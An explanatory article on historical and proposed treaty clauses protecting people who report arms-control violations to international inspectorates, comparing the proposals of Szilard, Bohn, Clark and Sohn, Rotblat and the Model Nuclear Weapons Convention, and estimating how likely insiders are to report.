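# Treaty guarantees of asylum, protection and international channels for people who report violations

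## Why a treaty might need the help of a state's own citizens

Treaty protections for people who report violations are clauses that would let someone tell an international body that their own government is breaking an arms treaty, and would protect that person afterwards. So far, most are only proposals. The person is a *reporter* (older texts also use "informer"), and the international body that checks compliance is the *inspectorate*.

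The physicist Leo Szilard raised the idea in 1946, in an essay on whether inspection could avert an arms race, according to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), a report on a Princeton University workshop. Several American writers took it up in the 1950s and early 1960s. Interest then faded, partly because of US worries about spying and partly because governments were building spy planes and satellites that seemed to do the same job. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had worked on the wartime atomic bomb and later co-founded the Pugwash movement of scientists, revived the idea in the early 1990s under the name *societal verification*.

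### What inspectors can see

Verifying a treaty means checking that the states that signed it are keeping it. In a typical scheme, each government declares its weapons, materials and factories. Inspectors visit the declared sites and compare what they count and measure with the declaration. Sensors and satellites help detect undeclared activity. When there is a discrepancy, the inspectorate asks for an explanation or for access. The best-known inspectorate is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which checks that states use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes.

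*Inspection for Disarmament* (Melman, 1958), which Melman edited at Columbia University, is still a good guide to what such a system can detect. It assumed a treaty that banned the production of all major weapons and took the United States as the country to inspect. Melman asked specialists to identify where inspection could work, and set up three "evasion teams" to think of ways to cheat.

The results were encouraging for large or conspicuous activities. Monitoring stations within 300 miles of a nuclear test would detect it from sound waves, ground tremors, the flash or the fallout. Radar would detect test launches of long-range missiles. Building missiles in quantity would also be hard to hide. Melman estimated that 200 to 400 large missiles could devastate any of the world's larger countries, and that making them would take 40,000 to 80,000 man-years. Some of the parts required machine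 tools accurate to millionths of an inch, which few factories had.

Satellites now routinely photograph large plants, and private groups have been able to buy such pictures since the 1990s. But someone has to choose which sites to look at. Most private analysts work in the United States and Western Europe, and *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* describes how their attention tends to go to countries that already worry the US government and its allies.

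### What they miss

Weapons research can look just like civilian research. One of Melman's contributors, Vincent Groupé, pointed out that a laboratory developing biological weapons uses much the same methods, equipment and staff as a medical one. Samples can fail to reveal the weapons work, because dangerous strains usually grow on a culture medium developed for that one strain. Inspectors who do not know the medium get a negative result and clear the laboratory. Detection becomes easier after the research is done, because mass production needs special incinerators and field tests need large guarded areas.

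Small workshops are nearly as hard to find. In Palestine under British rule, the Haganah, an underground Jewish army, ran a network of arms workshops with staffs that ranged from a handful to over a hundred. The British at least suspected that the network existed and could search house to house under curfew, but by Melman's account they found no more than one percent of the illegal arms. These were small arms, grenades and mortars, which are very different from missiles, and Melman's own check relied on people who had run the workshops and may have been proud of them. Still, the British were a capable force, and they found so little while getting almost no help from insiders; the Haganah's leaders knew of no proven British agent in their ranks.

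The worst problem is the stock of weapons that a state hides before the treaty takes effect. An inspectorate can ask every government to declare how many warheads it has on the first day, but then it has to check the figure. Records help, though a determined government can forge them. Two more of Melman's contributors, Cyrus Derman and Morton Klein, tried another method at a factory in the American Midwest. The method was to measure how inputs such as electricity relate to output today, then use old records of those inputs to estimate past output. The error could easily be too large for a check on stockpiled weapons. And if managers had steadily and secretly removed a fixed share of the product, the figures would barely have shown it. Melman called the problem substantially unsolved, and he agreed with one of his evasion teams that hiding stocks was the most promising way to cheat.

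Verification remains difficult despite better instruments. In November 2026 the IAEA could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of Iranian highly enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Iran had kept inspectors out of nearly all its declared sites since US and Israeli strikes in June 2025. The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reported that the agency did not even know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared. *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) reported that satellites had recorded vehicles near a tunnel complex there, but inspectors could not tell whether the plant held any nuclear material. This is mostly a failure of access, which Iran could end by admitting inspectors, but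 the people who built the plant presumably know where it is.

### Why a few hidden bombs matter

Rotblat (1993) argued in *Societal Verification* that gaps of this kind are not tolerable for nuclear weapons. Verification that is 90 to 95 percent effective is generally acceptable for other arms, he wrote, but some states will never accept a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons unless the error is very nearly zero.

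A small violation is more dangerous when the banned weapons are nuclear. Suppose two rivals each agree to scrap 2,000 tanks, and one secretly keeps 5 percent. Its 100 tanks are not enough to conquer much, and its rival has time to build more. If the weapons were nuclear warheads, the cheating state would have 100 while everyone else had none, and even five would be enough to threaten several cities. Rotblat called such threats blackmail. Suspicion alone also does damage, because a government that thinks its rival is hiding ten bombs has a reason to hide ten of its own.

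Rotblat cited no study for the 90 to 95 percent, and he did not say whether it means the share of weapons found or the chance of catching a cheat. His argument does not depend on the exact figure. A more serious challenge comes from Melman, who held that flawless inspection is neither attainable nor necessary, and that the gains from ending the arms race were worth some risk of successful evasion. They disagreed partly because Melman was worried about a secret force of several hundred missiles, while Rotblat was worried about a few bombs in a world that had given them up, which is much harder to rule out.

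Both men thought citizens could help, because people and instruments miss different violations. If instruments miss one violation in ten, and insiders would report half of those, then one in twenty goes undetected. A second satellite would not achieve this, because it could not see through the same roof either. But one in twenty is still far from Rotblat's standard. For only one in a hundred to go undetected, insiders would have to report nine in ten of the violations that instruments miss, which is a lot to ask of them.

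### The insider's position

Rotblat had in mind both members of the public who happen to find something out and people who work in the relevant laboratories and industries. The second group can know things that satellites cannot photograph, but they also have the most to lose by reporting them.

Suppose an engineer learns that her plant is making parts for a weapon that a treaty forbids. Her country treats this as a state secret, and telling foreigners about it may be treason. The treaty does not help her, because it binds her government but leaves her subject to her country's criminal law.

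In Germany after the First World War, citizens could be prosecuted for exposing their government's treaty violations. The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany an air force. In March 1929 the journalist Walter Kreiser accused the army of secretly building one, and in 1931 the supreme court sentenced him and his editor, Carl von Ossietzky, to eighteen months in prison. Tscheu (2026) explains in *Law, Foreign Policy, and the Question of Anti-Republicanism* that the treason law depended on harm to the "good of the Reich". Defendants argued that exposing illegal rearmament served that good, but the court treated this as a question of foreign policy and looked to the Foreign Office for the answer. The government whose army was breaking the treaty therefore had the main say on whether disclosing the violation was harmful. The student union AStA RWTH Aachen paraphrases the court's 1931 reasoning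 as being that a citizen owed loyalty to his country and could not take it upon himself to denounce treaty violations.

The courts were less harsh than their reputation suggests. According to Tscheu, the supreme court convicted eleven journalists of this kind of treason, most of them with communist ties. Tscheu also finds that prosecutors dropped most cases against republican journalists early, often because the Foreign Office asked them to. But members of illegal paramilitary units murdered people they took for traitors, and much of the public regarded any help to the Allied inspectors as betrayal.

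The engineer may also struggle to reach the inspectorate that needs her information, because its headquarters are abroad and her government may control the post, the telephone and the border. Even if she gets out, her husband and children may still be at home, where the government can punish them in her place.

Each of these difficulties calls for a different promise:

- Permission to report, or a duty to do so. National law has to stop treating the report as a crime. Rotblat wanted reporting to be both a right and a civic duty, in the treaty and in each country's own law.
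- Immunity from punishment. The usual form is a *non-penalisation clause*, in which states promise not to punish anyone, directly or indirectly, for reporting to the inspectorate.
- A way out of the country, for the family as well, and a lasting right to live somewhere else. Immunity is a promise from the very government that is cheating, so a sensible reporter will want an alternative.
- A *reporting channel* that works, meaning a route by which the report reaches the inspectorate, with some means of keeping it secret and of checking that nobody is blocking it. Melman suggested the ordinary post, with the inspectorate mailing itself a constant stream of test letters.

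The first two depend heavily on the good faith of the state under suspicion. The others depend on it less, because another country can grant asylum and a foreign body can run a channel. The state can still block both by closing its border or censoring its network.

### Reporters, spies, defectors and leakers

Governments tend to treat everyone who gives away secrets alike. The main difference lies in who receives the information.

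| Person | Who receives the information | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | The inspectorate, under the treaty | An imagined machinist writes to the inspectorate that her plant is cutting gears to missile tolerances |
| Spy | A foreign government, in secret | Julius Rosenberg passed American military secrets to the Soviet Union |
| Defector | A foreign government that takes the person in | Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk, left the Soviet embassy in Ottawa in 1945 with papers on Soviet spying in Canada |
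| Leaker | The press or the public | Kreiser published his article on the secret German air force |
| Employee who goes to a national regulator | An agency of the person's own state | George Galatis, an engineer, took his concerns about spent fuel at the Millstone nuclear plant to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in the 1990s |

The employee in the last row is most like the reporter, but her own state has invited the complaint, and it never leaves the country. A reporter has to bypass the state and take the report outside the country. One person can also move between rows, for instance by defecting and later talking to inspectors.

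Advocates of reporting have not always distinguished between these people. When Rotblat listed individuals whom states had punished for putting conscience above national law, he named the Soviet dissident Andrei Sakharov, the Israeli nuclear technician Mordechai Vanunu, who told a British newspaper about his country's weapons programme, and the Rosenbergs. None of them reported to an inspectorate, and the Rosenbergs are a poor example to use when trying to persuade a government that reporting is not espionage.

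A current example of the confusion involves Iran. In November 2026 the United States offered up to $20 million and "possible relocation" for information about Iran's nuclear programme, including its scientists and their movements, according to ETV Bharat's *US Offers Rs 188 Crore Reward And 'Possible Relocation'* (2026). Informants could write in confidence through Signal, an encrypted messaging service, or the anonymity network Tor, as Pakistan Times' *US offers up to $20 million for information on Iran’s nuclear programme* reported. The offer provides a channel and perhaps a way out, as a treaty might, along with a large reward. But the United States is at war with Iran, so an Iranian who accepts is giving information to the enemy, whatever her motives.

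Iran's foreign minister responded by asking the IAEA and the UN to condemn the bounty. The Business Times reported that Iran complained the bounty could draw the agency's inspectors into "clandestine intelligence gathering" for Washington. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, wrote back that his inspectors would try to protect confidential information.

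## What the proposed treaties would have said

The proposals for treaty protection, which date from 1945 to 2007, were meant to offer people who report violations something better than a bounty from a hostile government, and to have their own governments agree to it beforehand. Most of the proposals are a paragraph or two in a much larger plan for disarmament, and no state has adopted any of them.

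### Szilard's bill of rights for scientists

Szilard had the idea before his 1946 essay. On 22 September 1945, less than seven weeks after Hiroshima, Szilard (1945) told a conference on atomic energy at the University of Chicago that "purely mechanical gadgets like inspection" would not be enough. A subcommittee he led had worked out a set of proposals the afternoon before, and he admitted that he already had misgivings about them. He now thought the minimum was guaranteed immunity for scientists and engineers anywhere in the world who reported violations.

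Szilard wanted to secure this in two ways. Any scientist or engineer could obtain, on request, a status that took them out of their own government's jurisdiction. Every country would also revoke its espionage laws so far as they covered scientific and engineering secrets, leaving governments' technical secrets without legal protection. He called this a Bill of Rights, which would make scientists and engineers the guardians of the agreement.

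Revoking the espionage laws would help a reporter more than a promise of immunity. Someone who relies on immunity has to show that what she did counts as reporting, and a hostile court may disagree. If passing on technical secrets is no longer an offence, she doesn't have to show this. The major drawback is that governments would also lose protection for secrets that have nothing to do with cheating. Szilard doubted that a milder version would be easier to get. He compared the problem to crossing a brook, where people who try to wade get cold feet and turn back, so it is better to jump. In an address the day before, he had put the chance of success for any proposals for a durable peace at about 10 percent.

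The special status looks like that of a foreign diplomat, who lives in a country whose courts cannot try him. It was not asylum, since Szilard did not mention moving anywhere. An engineer with the special status would still need a home and an employer.

The essay, "Can We Avert an Arms Race by an Inspection System?", came out the following year in *One World or None* by Compton, Bohr and colleagues (1946), a book that explained the atomic bomb to the general public.

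### Bohn's crime of silence, and Melman's study

Lewis Bohn of the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, proposed that the arms agreement require every participating government to pass two criminal laws. One would punish anyone who violated the agreement, and the other would punish anyone who knew of a violation and kept it from the international control agency. Rotblat traced the proposal to a 1956 RAND memorandum, which he cited by way of Melman's book.

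Governments would also have to publicise these laws, and a government that failed to do so would commit a major violation of the treaty. This provision is clever because hidden weapons are hard to find, but anyone who reads a country's newspapers can tell whether its government is telling people to report them. According to Rotblat, Bohn also favoured financial and other rewards. The passage that Rotblat quotes contains no promise of immunity or asylum, so on its own it would criminalise an insider's silence but give her no stated protection if she spoke.

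RAND's *Psychological inspection* (1960) proposed that inspectors look for violations "in people, not in places", by concentrating on the people at various levels who would know about them. The paper presented this as a supplement to physical inspection that could cover almost anything an arms agreement might limit. For example, a secret order to develop a new weapon leaves little to photograph, but the people who receive it would know about the violation. Inspectors would seek these people out, whereas under most of the other proposals they would wait for volunteers.

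Melman's *Inspection for Disarmament* gave the idea its best-known name, *inspection by the people*, and placed it beside papers on aerial inspection and gyroscopes as another method with strengths and weaknesses. It was a feasibility study and did not offer a treaty text. Melman wrote that it was not a detailed statement of the procedures an inspectorate would use, and he left the political negotiation of disarmament to others. He had William Evan, one of his contributors, study public attitudes to the idea through a poll that asked people in six countries whether reporting should be a duty. He also insisted that no method of inspection can succeed unless the inspectorate is able to follow up suspicious evidence. This is especially true of reports from the public, which achieve very little if nobody is allowed to investigate them.

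### The Clark and Sohn plan

Two American lawyers, Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, wrote the first proposal in full legal form. Their book, *World Peace Through World Law*, appeared in 1958, and Melman listed it that year among the works on how disarmament might proceed. The reporting clauses that Rotblat quotes come from page 267 of the second edition, published in 1960, so 1960 is the safest date for their wording.

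The book rewrote the United Nations Charter, article by article, so that the UN could disarm every country and keep it disarmed. Baratta's *The Clark-Sohn Plan* calls this a minimalist plan of world government. The new UN would have had real power, but only over war and peace. Countries would have disbanded all their military forces in steps over ten years, leaving a World Peace Force as the only armed body.

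Several features of the revised Charter matter for reporters:

- The peoples of the world would elect the General Assembly. At present governments appoint the delegates and tell them how to vote.
- The Assembly would have primary responsibility for peace and could enact laws. An Executive Council would carry them out in place of the Security Council, and no great power would have a veto.
- The laws would bind individuals as well as states. New world courts could try anyone accused of breaking them, including a head of government.
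- A UN Inspection Service would supervise how nations and individuals met their obligations at every stage of disarmament.

An ordinary arms treaty leaves the engineer subject only to her own country's law. In the Clark and Sohn plan, both she and the minister who ordered the secret work would also be subject to world law. A clause addressed directly to "any person" therefore makes more sense there than in most treaties.

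### The Clark and Sohn clauses

The clauses were in an annex to the Charter. Their three sentences covered the duty, the rewards and asylum, and punishment.

Clark and Sohn's proposal would have required any person with "any information concerning any violation" to report all of it immediately to the UN Inspection Service. The duty covered foreigners and passers-by as well as employees, and set no minimum level of seriousness or certainty. Read literally, it would have applied to a canteen worker who had overheard a rumour, and would have required people who committed a violation to report themselves. People could have reported without first going to their employer or government. Unlike Bohn, Clark and Sohn attached no penalty for silence in this passage.

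**Rewards and asylum.** The General Assembly "shall enact regulations" on granting rewards to people who supplied information, and on providing asylum to them and their families. Writers who credit Clark and Sohn with a right to asylum are therefore slightly generous. The sentence obliges the Assembly to make rules, but it does not itself entitle anybody to anything. The Assembly would have had to settle nearly every practical question:

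- which country takes the reporter in, and whether that country can refuse;
- whether the reporter has to be in danger, and who decides;
- who counts as family;
- how long they may stay, and whether they may work;
- who pays.

Leaving so much to later rules was less risky in this plan than it would be today. Clark and Sohn's General Assembly would have had the power to legislate and would have answered to voters. The present one can mostly only recommend, and its members are governments, some of which might be the subject of reports. Still, in the treaty's first months, anyone who knew of a violation would have had to report it at once, while asylum was still only a prospect.

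The sentence includes families, which is an important addition, but it provides for asylum and not resettlement. Someone can have permission to stay in a country without a job, a home or any assurance of remaining permanently.

No nation could penalise, "directly, or indirectly", any person or any public or private organisation for supplying information to the UN about a violation of the annex. The word "indirectly" is important because it also forbids reprisals other than prosecution, such as taking away a reporter's passport or having her son refused a university place. Because the clause covers organisations, a trade union or a scientific society could report in its own name, so that no single member has to.

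The clause has two gaps. It binds only nations, so it doesn't cover a private employer who dismisses a reporter unless a government is behind the dismissal. It also protects information about "any violation" but doesn't mention suspected ones. Suppose the engineer reports in good faith that her plant is making missile parts, but they turn out to be for a weather rocket. Her government could argue that there was no violation, so the protection never applied to her. That is a harsh reading and probably not what the drafters intended, but reporters will often be unsure of their facts, and they need to know whether they are protected before they write.

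### Szilard's million dollars

Szilard returned to the subject in 1961 with a very different approach, in a satirical story, *The Voice of the Dolphins*, and in a paper for a Pugwash meeting at Stowe, Vermont. In *On Disarmament*, Szilard (1961) argued that writing inspection into the treaty at all was a mistake. No treaty could provide for every evasion, and drafting one that tried would take many years. But the United States, the Soviet Union and China could each withdraw whenever they liked, so if all three wanted disarmament to last, each would have to convince the other two that it was not cheating. The treaty only had to recognise this, and each country could then choose how to convince the others.

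Szilard suggested that the President of the United States speak on television and radio after an initial period in which countries could still keep some military secrets. The President would explain why the government wanted the agreement to last. He would admit that violations might occur, and describe them as the work of over-zealous subordinate agencies that misunderstood the country's interests. He would say that citizens, above all scientists and engineers, therefore had a patriotic duty to look for violations and report them to an International Control Commission.

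Anyone who disclosed a major violation would receive a million dollars from the President's Contingency Fund, free of income tax. A recipient who preferred to live in luxury abroad could leave with his family and take the money with him, without currency restrictions. In the other version, which Rotblat summarises from *The Voice of the Dolphins*, the accused government would pay the million and get it back if the information proved wrong.

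This is much closer to resettlement than anything in Clark and Sohn, because the reporter's family goes too and they have plenty to live on. Szilard did not arrange for any country to admit them, but he may have assumed, reasonably, that most countries would accept a millionaire.

Szilard saw two problems with his scheme. If nobody was hiding any bombs, people would get tired of looking. The scheme also would not work in the Soviet Union, where citizens would find it hard to believe that any agency had acted against the government's orders.

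His solution was a game in which the government would appoint committees of three to seven people and have each hide a real bomb or rocket. To keep it hidden, members could lie, cheat and threaten, and they would earn a yearly bonus equal to their salary for as long as they succeeded. For each hidden weapon, the government would give the Control Commission a sealed, numbered envelope describing how and where it was hidden, and it would add other envelopes containing only a blank sheet. Citizens would hunt for the weapons for a substantial reward, and each time they found one, the government would identify the matching envelope.

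Other countries could measure the results by opening some of the remaining envelopes at random. Suppose the Commission holds 1,000 envelopes, foreign governments open 50, and five contain descriptions of hidden bombs. Then roughly 100 bombs are still hidden. If citizens have found 300, they have found about three in four. Repeated checks would show how long a bomb tends to stay hidden. Szilard argued that an illegal bomb would be just as likely to be discovered as one hidden for the game, so a government could see from the game that cheating would fail.

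That last step is doubtful. A government that wanted to keep ten illegal bombs could use its best hiding places and most loyal guards for them, and leave the rest to the committees. But the game makes reporting safer, an advantage Szilard did not mention. A citizen who finds a hidden bomb cannot tell whether it is part of the game, so she can report it without accusing her government, and the government can hardly punish her for taking part.

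Szilard had raised citizen reporting with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, on 5 October 1960, and had discussed it privately in Moscow that December. He came away convinced that the Soviet government would seriously consider creating conditions in which Americans could rely on Soviet citizens to report violations, but he was less sure that it would be able to do so.

### Rotblat's revival

Rotblat brought the older proposals together in a chapter for a book on a world without nuclear weapons, and published a modified version as an article. Some bibliographies date the book to 1992 and others to 1993. He borrowed much of his treaty language from Bohn and from Clark and Sohn. They had wanted to control all or nearly all arms, but he thought the clauses had a better chance in a treaty that dealt only with nuclear weapons.

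Rotblat mainly insisted that the right and duty to report appear in national law as well as in the treaty. He accepted that governments might see this as an infringement of sovereignty, but replied that every treaty requires states to give up some. He noted that the British House of Commons had already conceded that European Community law took precedence over British law. That example is weaker now than it was in 1993 because Britain has left the European Union.

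He was less enthusiastic than his predecessors about paying people who reported violations. He thought that rewards beyond expenses might be counterproductive and encourage false reports, and that people should report out of a sense of moral obligation. He also wanted penalties for deliberately false information, which neither Clark and Sohn's three sentences nor Szilard's paper had included. On asylum, he only quoted Clark and Sohn.

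### The Model Nuclear Weapons Convention

The most detailed text came from outside government. In response to the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion on the legality of nuclear weapons, four organisations of lawyers, doctors, scientists and engineers convened a group to draft a treaty that would abolish the weapons. Peter Weiss, one of the drafters, recalls in *Taking the Law Seriously* (2011) that their sessions were sometimes heated and that some of them played sceptics. The group released the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention in April 1997, and Costa Rica submitted it to the UN that autumn.

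The wording discussed here comes from the revised version that Costa Rica and Malaysia submitted ten years later, in the United Nations' *Letter dated 17 December 2007 from the Permanent Representatives of Costa Rica* (2008). The two governments offered it as a work in progress and did not expect a real treaty to reproduce it exactly. Square brackets mark wording where the drafters disagreed or wanted to suggest alternatives.

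The draft lists "citizen and non-governmental reporting" among the elements of verification, alongside on-site inspections and a monitoring system. Weiss calls this a novel contribution to disarmament practice, which is fair, although the idea itself was already half a century old. Article VII, on the rights and obligations of persons, gives the details.

The article requires people to report any violation to the Agency, a new inspectorate that the treaty would set up. This duty "takes precedence over any obligation not to disclose information" under national security laws or employment contracts, so it would override the engineer's secrecy oath. None of the earlier texts dealt so directly with her problem. Clark and Sohn told her to report and forbade her government to punish her, but they did not release her from the oath.

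Reporters would then have several protections at home:

- They keep their full civil and political rights, and states must make sure that nobody loses rights or privileges for reporting a suspected violation.
- No one may arrest, prosecute or try a person for giving information about a known or suspected violation to the Agency or to the National Authority, the office that each state sets up to deal with it. The words "in good faith" appear here in square brackets, so the drafters had not agreed on whether to require it.
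- Employers may not discriminate against employees or job applicants who have reported a violation, opposed a suspected one or helped with an investigation.
- Anyone who suffers an adverse national decision because of what they told the Agency may appeal to the Agency, whose ruling is final. The deadline for appeals is blank.

This covers private employers and people who turn out to be mistaken, which closes both gaps in Clark and Sohn. The appeal is the most ambitious part, because it would let an international body overrule a national court on matters of that country's secrets.

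The draft also gives a person who reports a violation to the Agency "the right of asylum in all other States Parties" if their safety or security is in danger in the country where they live, permanently or temporarily. The Agency and every member state must protect them. An engineer working abroad on a two-year contract would therefore qualify if she was in danger in the country where she was working. Clark and Sohn had left asylum to later regulations, but this draft makes it a right in the treaty itself.

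In other respects the paragraph is weaker. It does not mention families. It refers to a person "reporting a violation", although the neighbouring paragraphs refer to suspected violations, and it covers reports to the Agency but not to a National Authority. If a reporter went to her own country's office first, as a cautious person might, the treaty would give her immunity from prosecution but no clear claim to asylum. These may be drafting slips, but a government that did not want to admit her could use them to refuse.

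Confidentiality is even less certain. One paragraph, entirely in square brackets, would have the Agency keep reports confidential until someone lodges formal charges, except as far as an investigation requires. But the article on verification provides that information obtained through the verification system "shall be made available to all States Parties", except for confidential matters unrelated to the treaty. Since citizen reporting is part of that system, the accused government might be entitled to read the report. People reporting violations would probably care about this more than anything else in the text, and a negotiated treaty would have to settle it.

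The drafters also disagreed on whether the Agency's Executive Council should be allowed to compensate people who provide important information, so that paragraph is in brackets. A further paragraph, without brackets, covers people who have broken the treaty themselves. They may escape punishment if they confess before the Agency hears of the violation from someone else, depending on how serious it was and whether they confessed in time to prevent or undo the harm. This is practical because the people running a secret weapons programme usually know the most about it.

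Weiss objected to this leniency on legal grounds because it would give the Agency the powers of a prosecutor or judge, which would be rather unusual for such a body. He also worried about the requirement that every state pass laws to carry out the treaty, including laws to protect reporters. In some countries, such as France and Germany, treaties take effect in domestic law automatically, so he thought a universal requirement might go too far and cause delay. But in Britain and other Commonwealth countries, a treaty has no force in the courts until the legislature passes a law to carry it out. A British reporter would need that law before she wrote her letter, so a short delay seems worth accepting.

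Like Bohn's proposal, the draft also requires each state to spread information about the treaty's requirements and include them in the training of relevant personnel. Bohn would have made failure to do so a major violation, but the draft does not.

### The proposals compared

The table covers the terms described above. A dash means that those terms do not deal with the point.

| Proposal | Duty to report | Immunity | Asylum or exit | Reward | Channel |
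|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard, 1945 | Scientists and engineers as guardians of the agreement | Guaranteed; no espionage laws for technical secrets | Status outside the home government's jurisdiction | – | – |
| Bohn, 1956 | Silence is a crime under national law | – | – | Financial and other | International control agency |
| Melman, 1958 | Tested in an opinion poll | – | – | – | Ordinary post, checked with test letters |
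| Clark and Sohn, 1960 | Any person, immediately | No direct or indirect penalty by any nation | For reporters and families, under later rules | Under later rules | UN Inspection Service |
| Szilard, 1961 | Patriotic duty announced by the President | – | Freedom to leave with family and money | $1 million, tax-free | International Control Commission |
| Rotblat, 1992–93 | Right and civic duty, in the treaty and national law | Reporting ceases to be a crime | Quotes Clark and Sohn | Expenses only, as a rule | UN authority |
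| Model Convention, 2007 | All persons; overrides secrecy laws and contracts | No arrest, trial or loss of rights; protection at work | Right of asylum in all other member states if in danger | Possible, but disputed | The Agency or a National Authority |

The later texts are generally better drafted, but not better for the reporter in every respect. The Model Convention has by far the strongest legal protection. Read literally, though, it would admit the engineer to any other member state but not her husband and children. Clark and Sohn had included the family almost fifty years earlier. Only Szilard, in 1961, gave the reporter enough to live on after leaving.

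The proposals also differ in who has to keep the promises made to the reporter. In Szilard's 1961 scheme, nearly everything depends on her own President, who pays the award and lets her family leave. That works if the cheats are over-zealous subordinates, but if the President ordered the cheating, she is relying on him to reward her for exposing it. Under the Model Convention, she could turn to other governments if she could reach one.

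## Whether insiders would know of a violation and report it

All these proposals assume that someone knows about the violation and would be willing to report it. Without such a person, even the Model Convention's right of asylum protects nobody, and the inspectorate can rely only on its instruments.

### The manpower argument

Melman begins his case that such people would exist with the price of a missile. In 1958 an intercontinental missile cost about $2 million to build in quantity, excluding the warhead, research and factory. At about $5 per hour of labour, including overheads, that is 400,000 hours, or 200 people working for a year. He therefore calculated that 200 to 400 missiles would take 40,000 to 80,000 man-years. He expected the whole effort to last about two years, which implies a workforce of 20,000 to 40,000.

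These people would do many different jobs. Each missile had 20,000 to 30,000 parts, which people would have to make, test, assemble, pack, transport and store. Others would have to position or hide the finished weapons. Melman thought that "defection by even one man" would reveal that the effort existed and something of its character. Violators would therefore need everyone to keep quiet, because one good letter would be enough for an inspectorate with the power to follow it up.

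A little arithmetic shows why this is attractive. Suppose that *n* insiders know about the violation, and that each of them independently reports it with probability *q*. The chance that a particular insider keeps quiet is 1 − q, and the chance that they all do is (1 − q)^n. The chance of at least one report is therefore:

1 − (1 − q)^n

Let *q* be 0.002, so that only one insider in 500 would report.

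| Insiders who know | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|
| 6 | 1% |
| 50 | 10% |
| 350 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 86% |
| 2,300 | 99% |

If only 1 in 500 insiders would report a violation, a report is almost certain with 40,000 insiders and has an 86 percent chance with 1,000. A group of 50 would reach 86 percent only if each member were about twenty times as willing to report.

### Where the formula goes wrong

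The *n* in the formula is the number of people who know about the violation, which can be far smaller than the number who work on it. Melman's 400,000 hours include the labour that goes into raw materials, components and electric power, so some of that labour is done by steelworkers and power station staff who would not know they were helping to build a missile. (The total also falls if machines, including AI systems, take over some of the work.) Even people who make parts for the weapon may not know what it is. Melman noted that workers in American industry often made parts without knowing the final product, sometimes because managers preferred it, and that the Manhattan Project had used the same practice extensively to build the atomic bomb in secret.

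Portnoy (1971), in *Arms Control Procedure*, a law journal article reassessing inspection by the people, argued that the chance of a report depends on how many workers would realise what they were contributing to. He was replying to an earlier writer, who had argued that no government could keep every potential reporter out of a manufacturing process as large as that of the V-2, the German rocket of the Second World War, which had over 80,000 parts. If 1,000 people work on a project but only one in twenty understands it, the number of potential reporters falls to 50 and the chance of a report drops from 86 percent to 10 percent. Portnoy thought the number who understood might be particularly small in the Soviet Union, where even high officials knew only part of what was happening.

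Melman and Portnoy both wanted the inspectorate to tell the public what to look for. Melman's list included parts made to unusual tolerances, military work in college workshops, and certain kinds of accident. Portnoy suggested advertisements in technical journals. A machinist who knew that the inspectorate had asked about gears of a certain precision could then report making them without knowing what they were for. This should work reasonably well for parts that only a weapon needs. It would do little for guidance electronics, which John Walsh, one of Melman's contributors, thought a violator could build from components sold in ordinary radio shops.

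People outside the project might also notice signs of a violation. L. S. Penrose, another contributor to Melman's study, suggested that hospitals could look for symptoms of heavy radiation exposure. Rotblat wanted organisations of scientists to keep a register of their colleagues and note when someone changed jobs or stopped publishing, or when a university hired more young engineers than its stated project could justify. He thought they could do this without appearing to spy on one another, which seems optimistic. These clues would increase the number of people who could report a violation, but mostly they would show only that something unusual was happening, and the inspectorate would have to find out what it was.

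The formula also treats *q* as the same for everybody. Suppose instead that one person in 50 would report with a probability of 10 percent, and that the rest never would. The average is still 0.002. But if the security service can identify these people and give their jobs to others who would never report, the chance of a report falls to zero, however many people work on the project. Real vetting is much less accurate than this, but even imperfect vetting can make a report much less likely than the formula implies.

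Portnoy quoted a more hopeful view from an earlier study of Soviet research. The study held that idealistic scientists would be weak links in any large secret project unless the government frightened them or chose them for fanatical patriotism, and that fanatics are not usually very creative. This is some comfort if the government needs to invent a new weapon, but less if it wants to copy an old design or guard a stockpile.

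Fear causes a different problem because it can silence all insiders at once, so their decisions to report are not independent. If the government is equally likely to be so frightening that nobody reports or lax enough for each insider to report with probability 0.004, the average probability is again 0.002. But 1,000 insiders now give only a 49 percent chance of at least one report, and 40,000 raise it only to 50 percent. Melman accepted that a government that ruled by terror could conceivably enforce silence even among people who resented the weapons programme.

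If insiders all believed the violation was justified, the effect would be the same as if they were all afraid. Portnoy expected people who got contradictory messages from their government to do nothing, especially if circumstances had changed since the treaty and the violation now looked reasonable.

On the other hand, the inspectorate is more likely to hear of a violation the longer it lasts. The example treats *q* as one chance over the whole life of the project. If it is a chance per year, 50 people who guard a hidden stock for twenty years have as many opportunities to report it as 1,000 people in one year, which brings the figure back up to 86 percent. That is too high, since someone who has kept a secret for ten years will probably keep it for an eleventh. But people also retire, fall out with their employers and change their minds about their governments, so a secret is harder to keep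 for decades than for two years.

### A few bombs in suitcases

The number of insiders also depends on what the treaty allows. Portnoy compared two agreements. One would freeze the American and Soviet missile forces at over 1,000 on land and 500 at sea. To upset that balance, either side would need so many extra weapons that many thousands of its citizens would know about them. The other agreement would abolish nuclear weapons, and "a small cabal of scientists and politicians" might be able to cheat by assembling three or four warheads that would fit in suitcases.

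This is a problem for advocates of reporting, because the manpower argument is weakest for the complete abolition that Rotblat wanted, where by his own account even a few hidden bombs would be intolerable. The argument is strongest for treaties that leave each side with plenty of weapons, since a little undetected cheating matters least there.

Rotblat nevertheless thought that reporting would work better for nuclear weapons than for others, because making or hiding them requires complex facilities and many people with specialised skills. His argument is fairly convincing for a country that starts from nothing. According to one of the papers in Melman's study, a plant to separate uranium-235, the kind used in bombs, cost about $1 billion in the 1950s, and a government could hardly build one without a large staff. The argument is less convincing for a government that held back some uranium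 or plutonium before the treaty took effect, because it has already done most of the work.

One of Melman's evasion teams described weapons that as few as six men could operate. If only those six knew, the example gives a 1 percent chance of a report. Melman answered that six men would need the help of at least part of the population to carry on a military campaign. That is true, but nuclear blackmail does not require a campaign.

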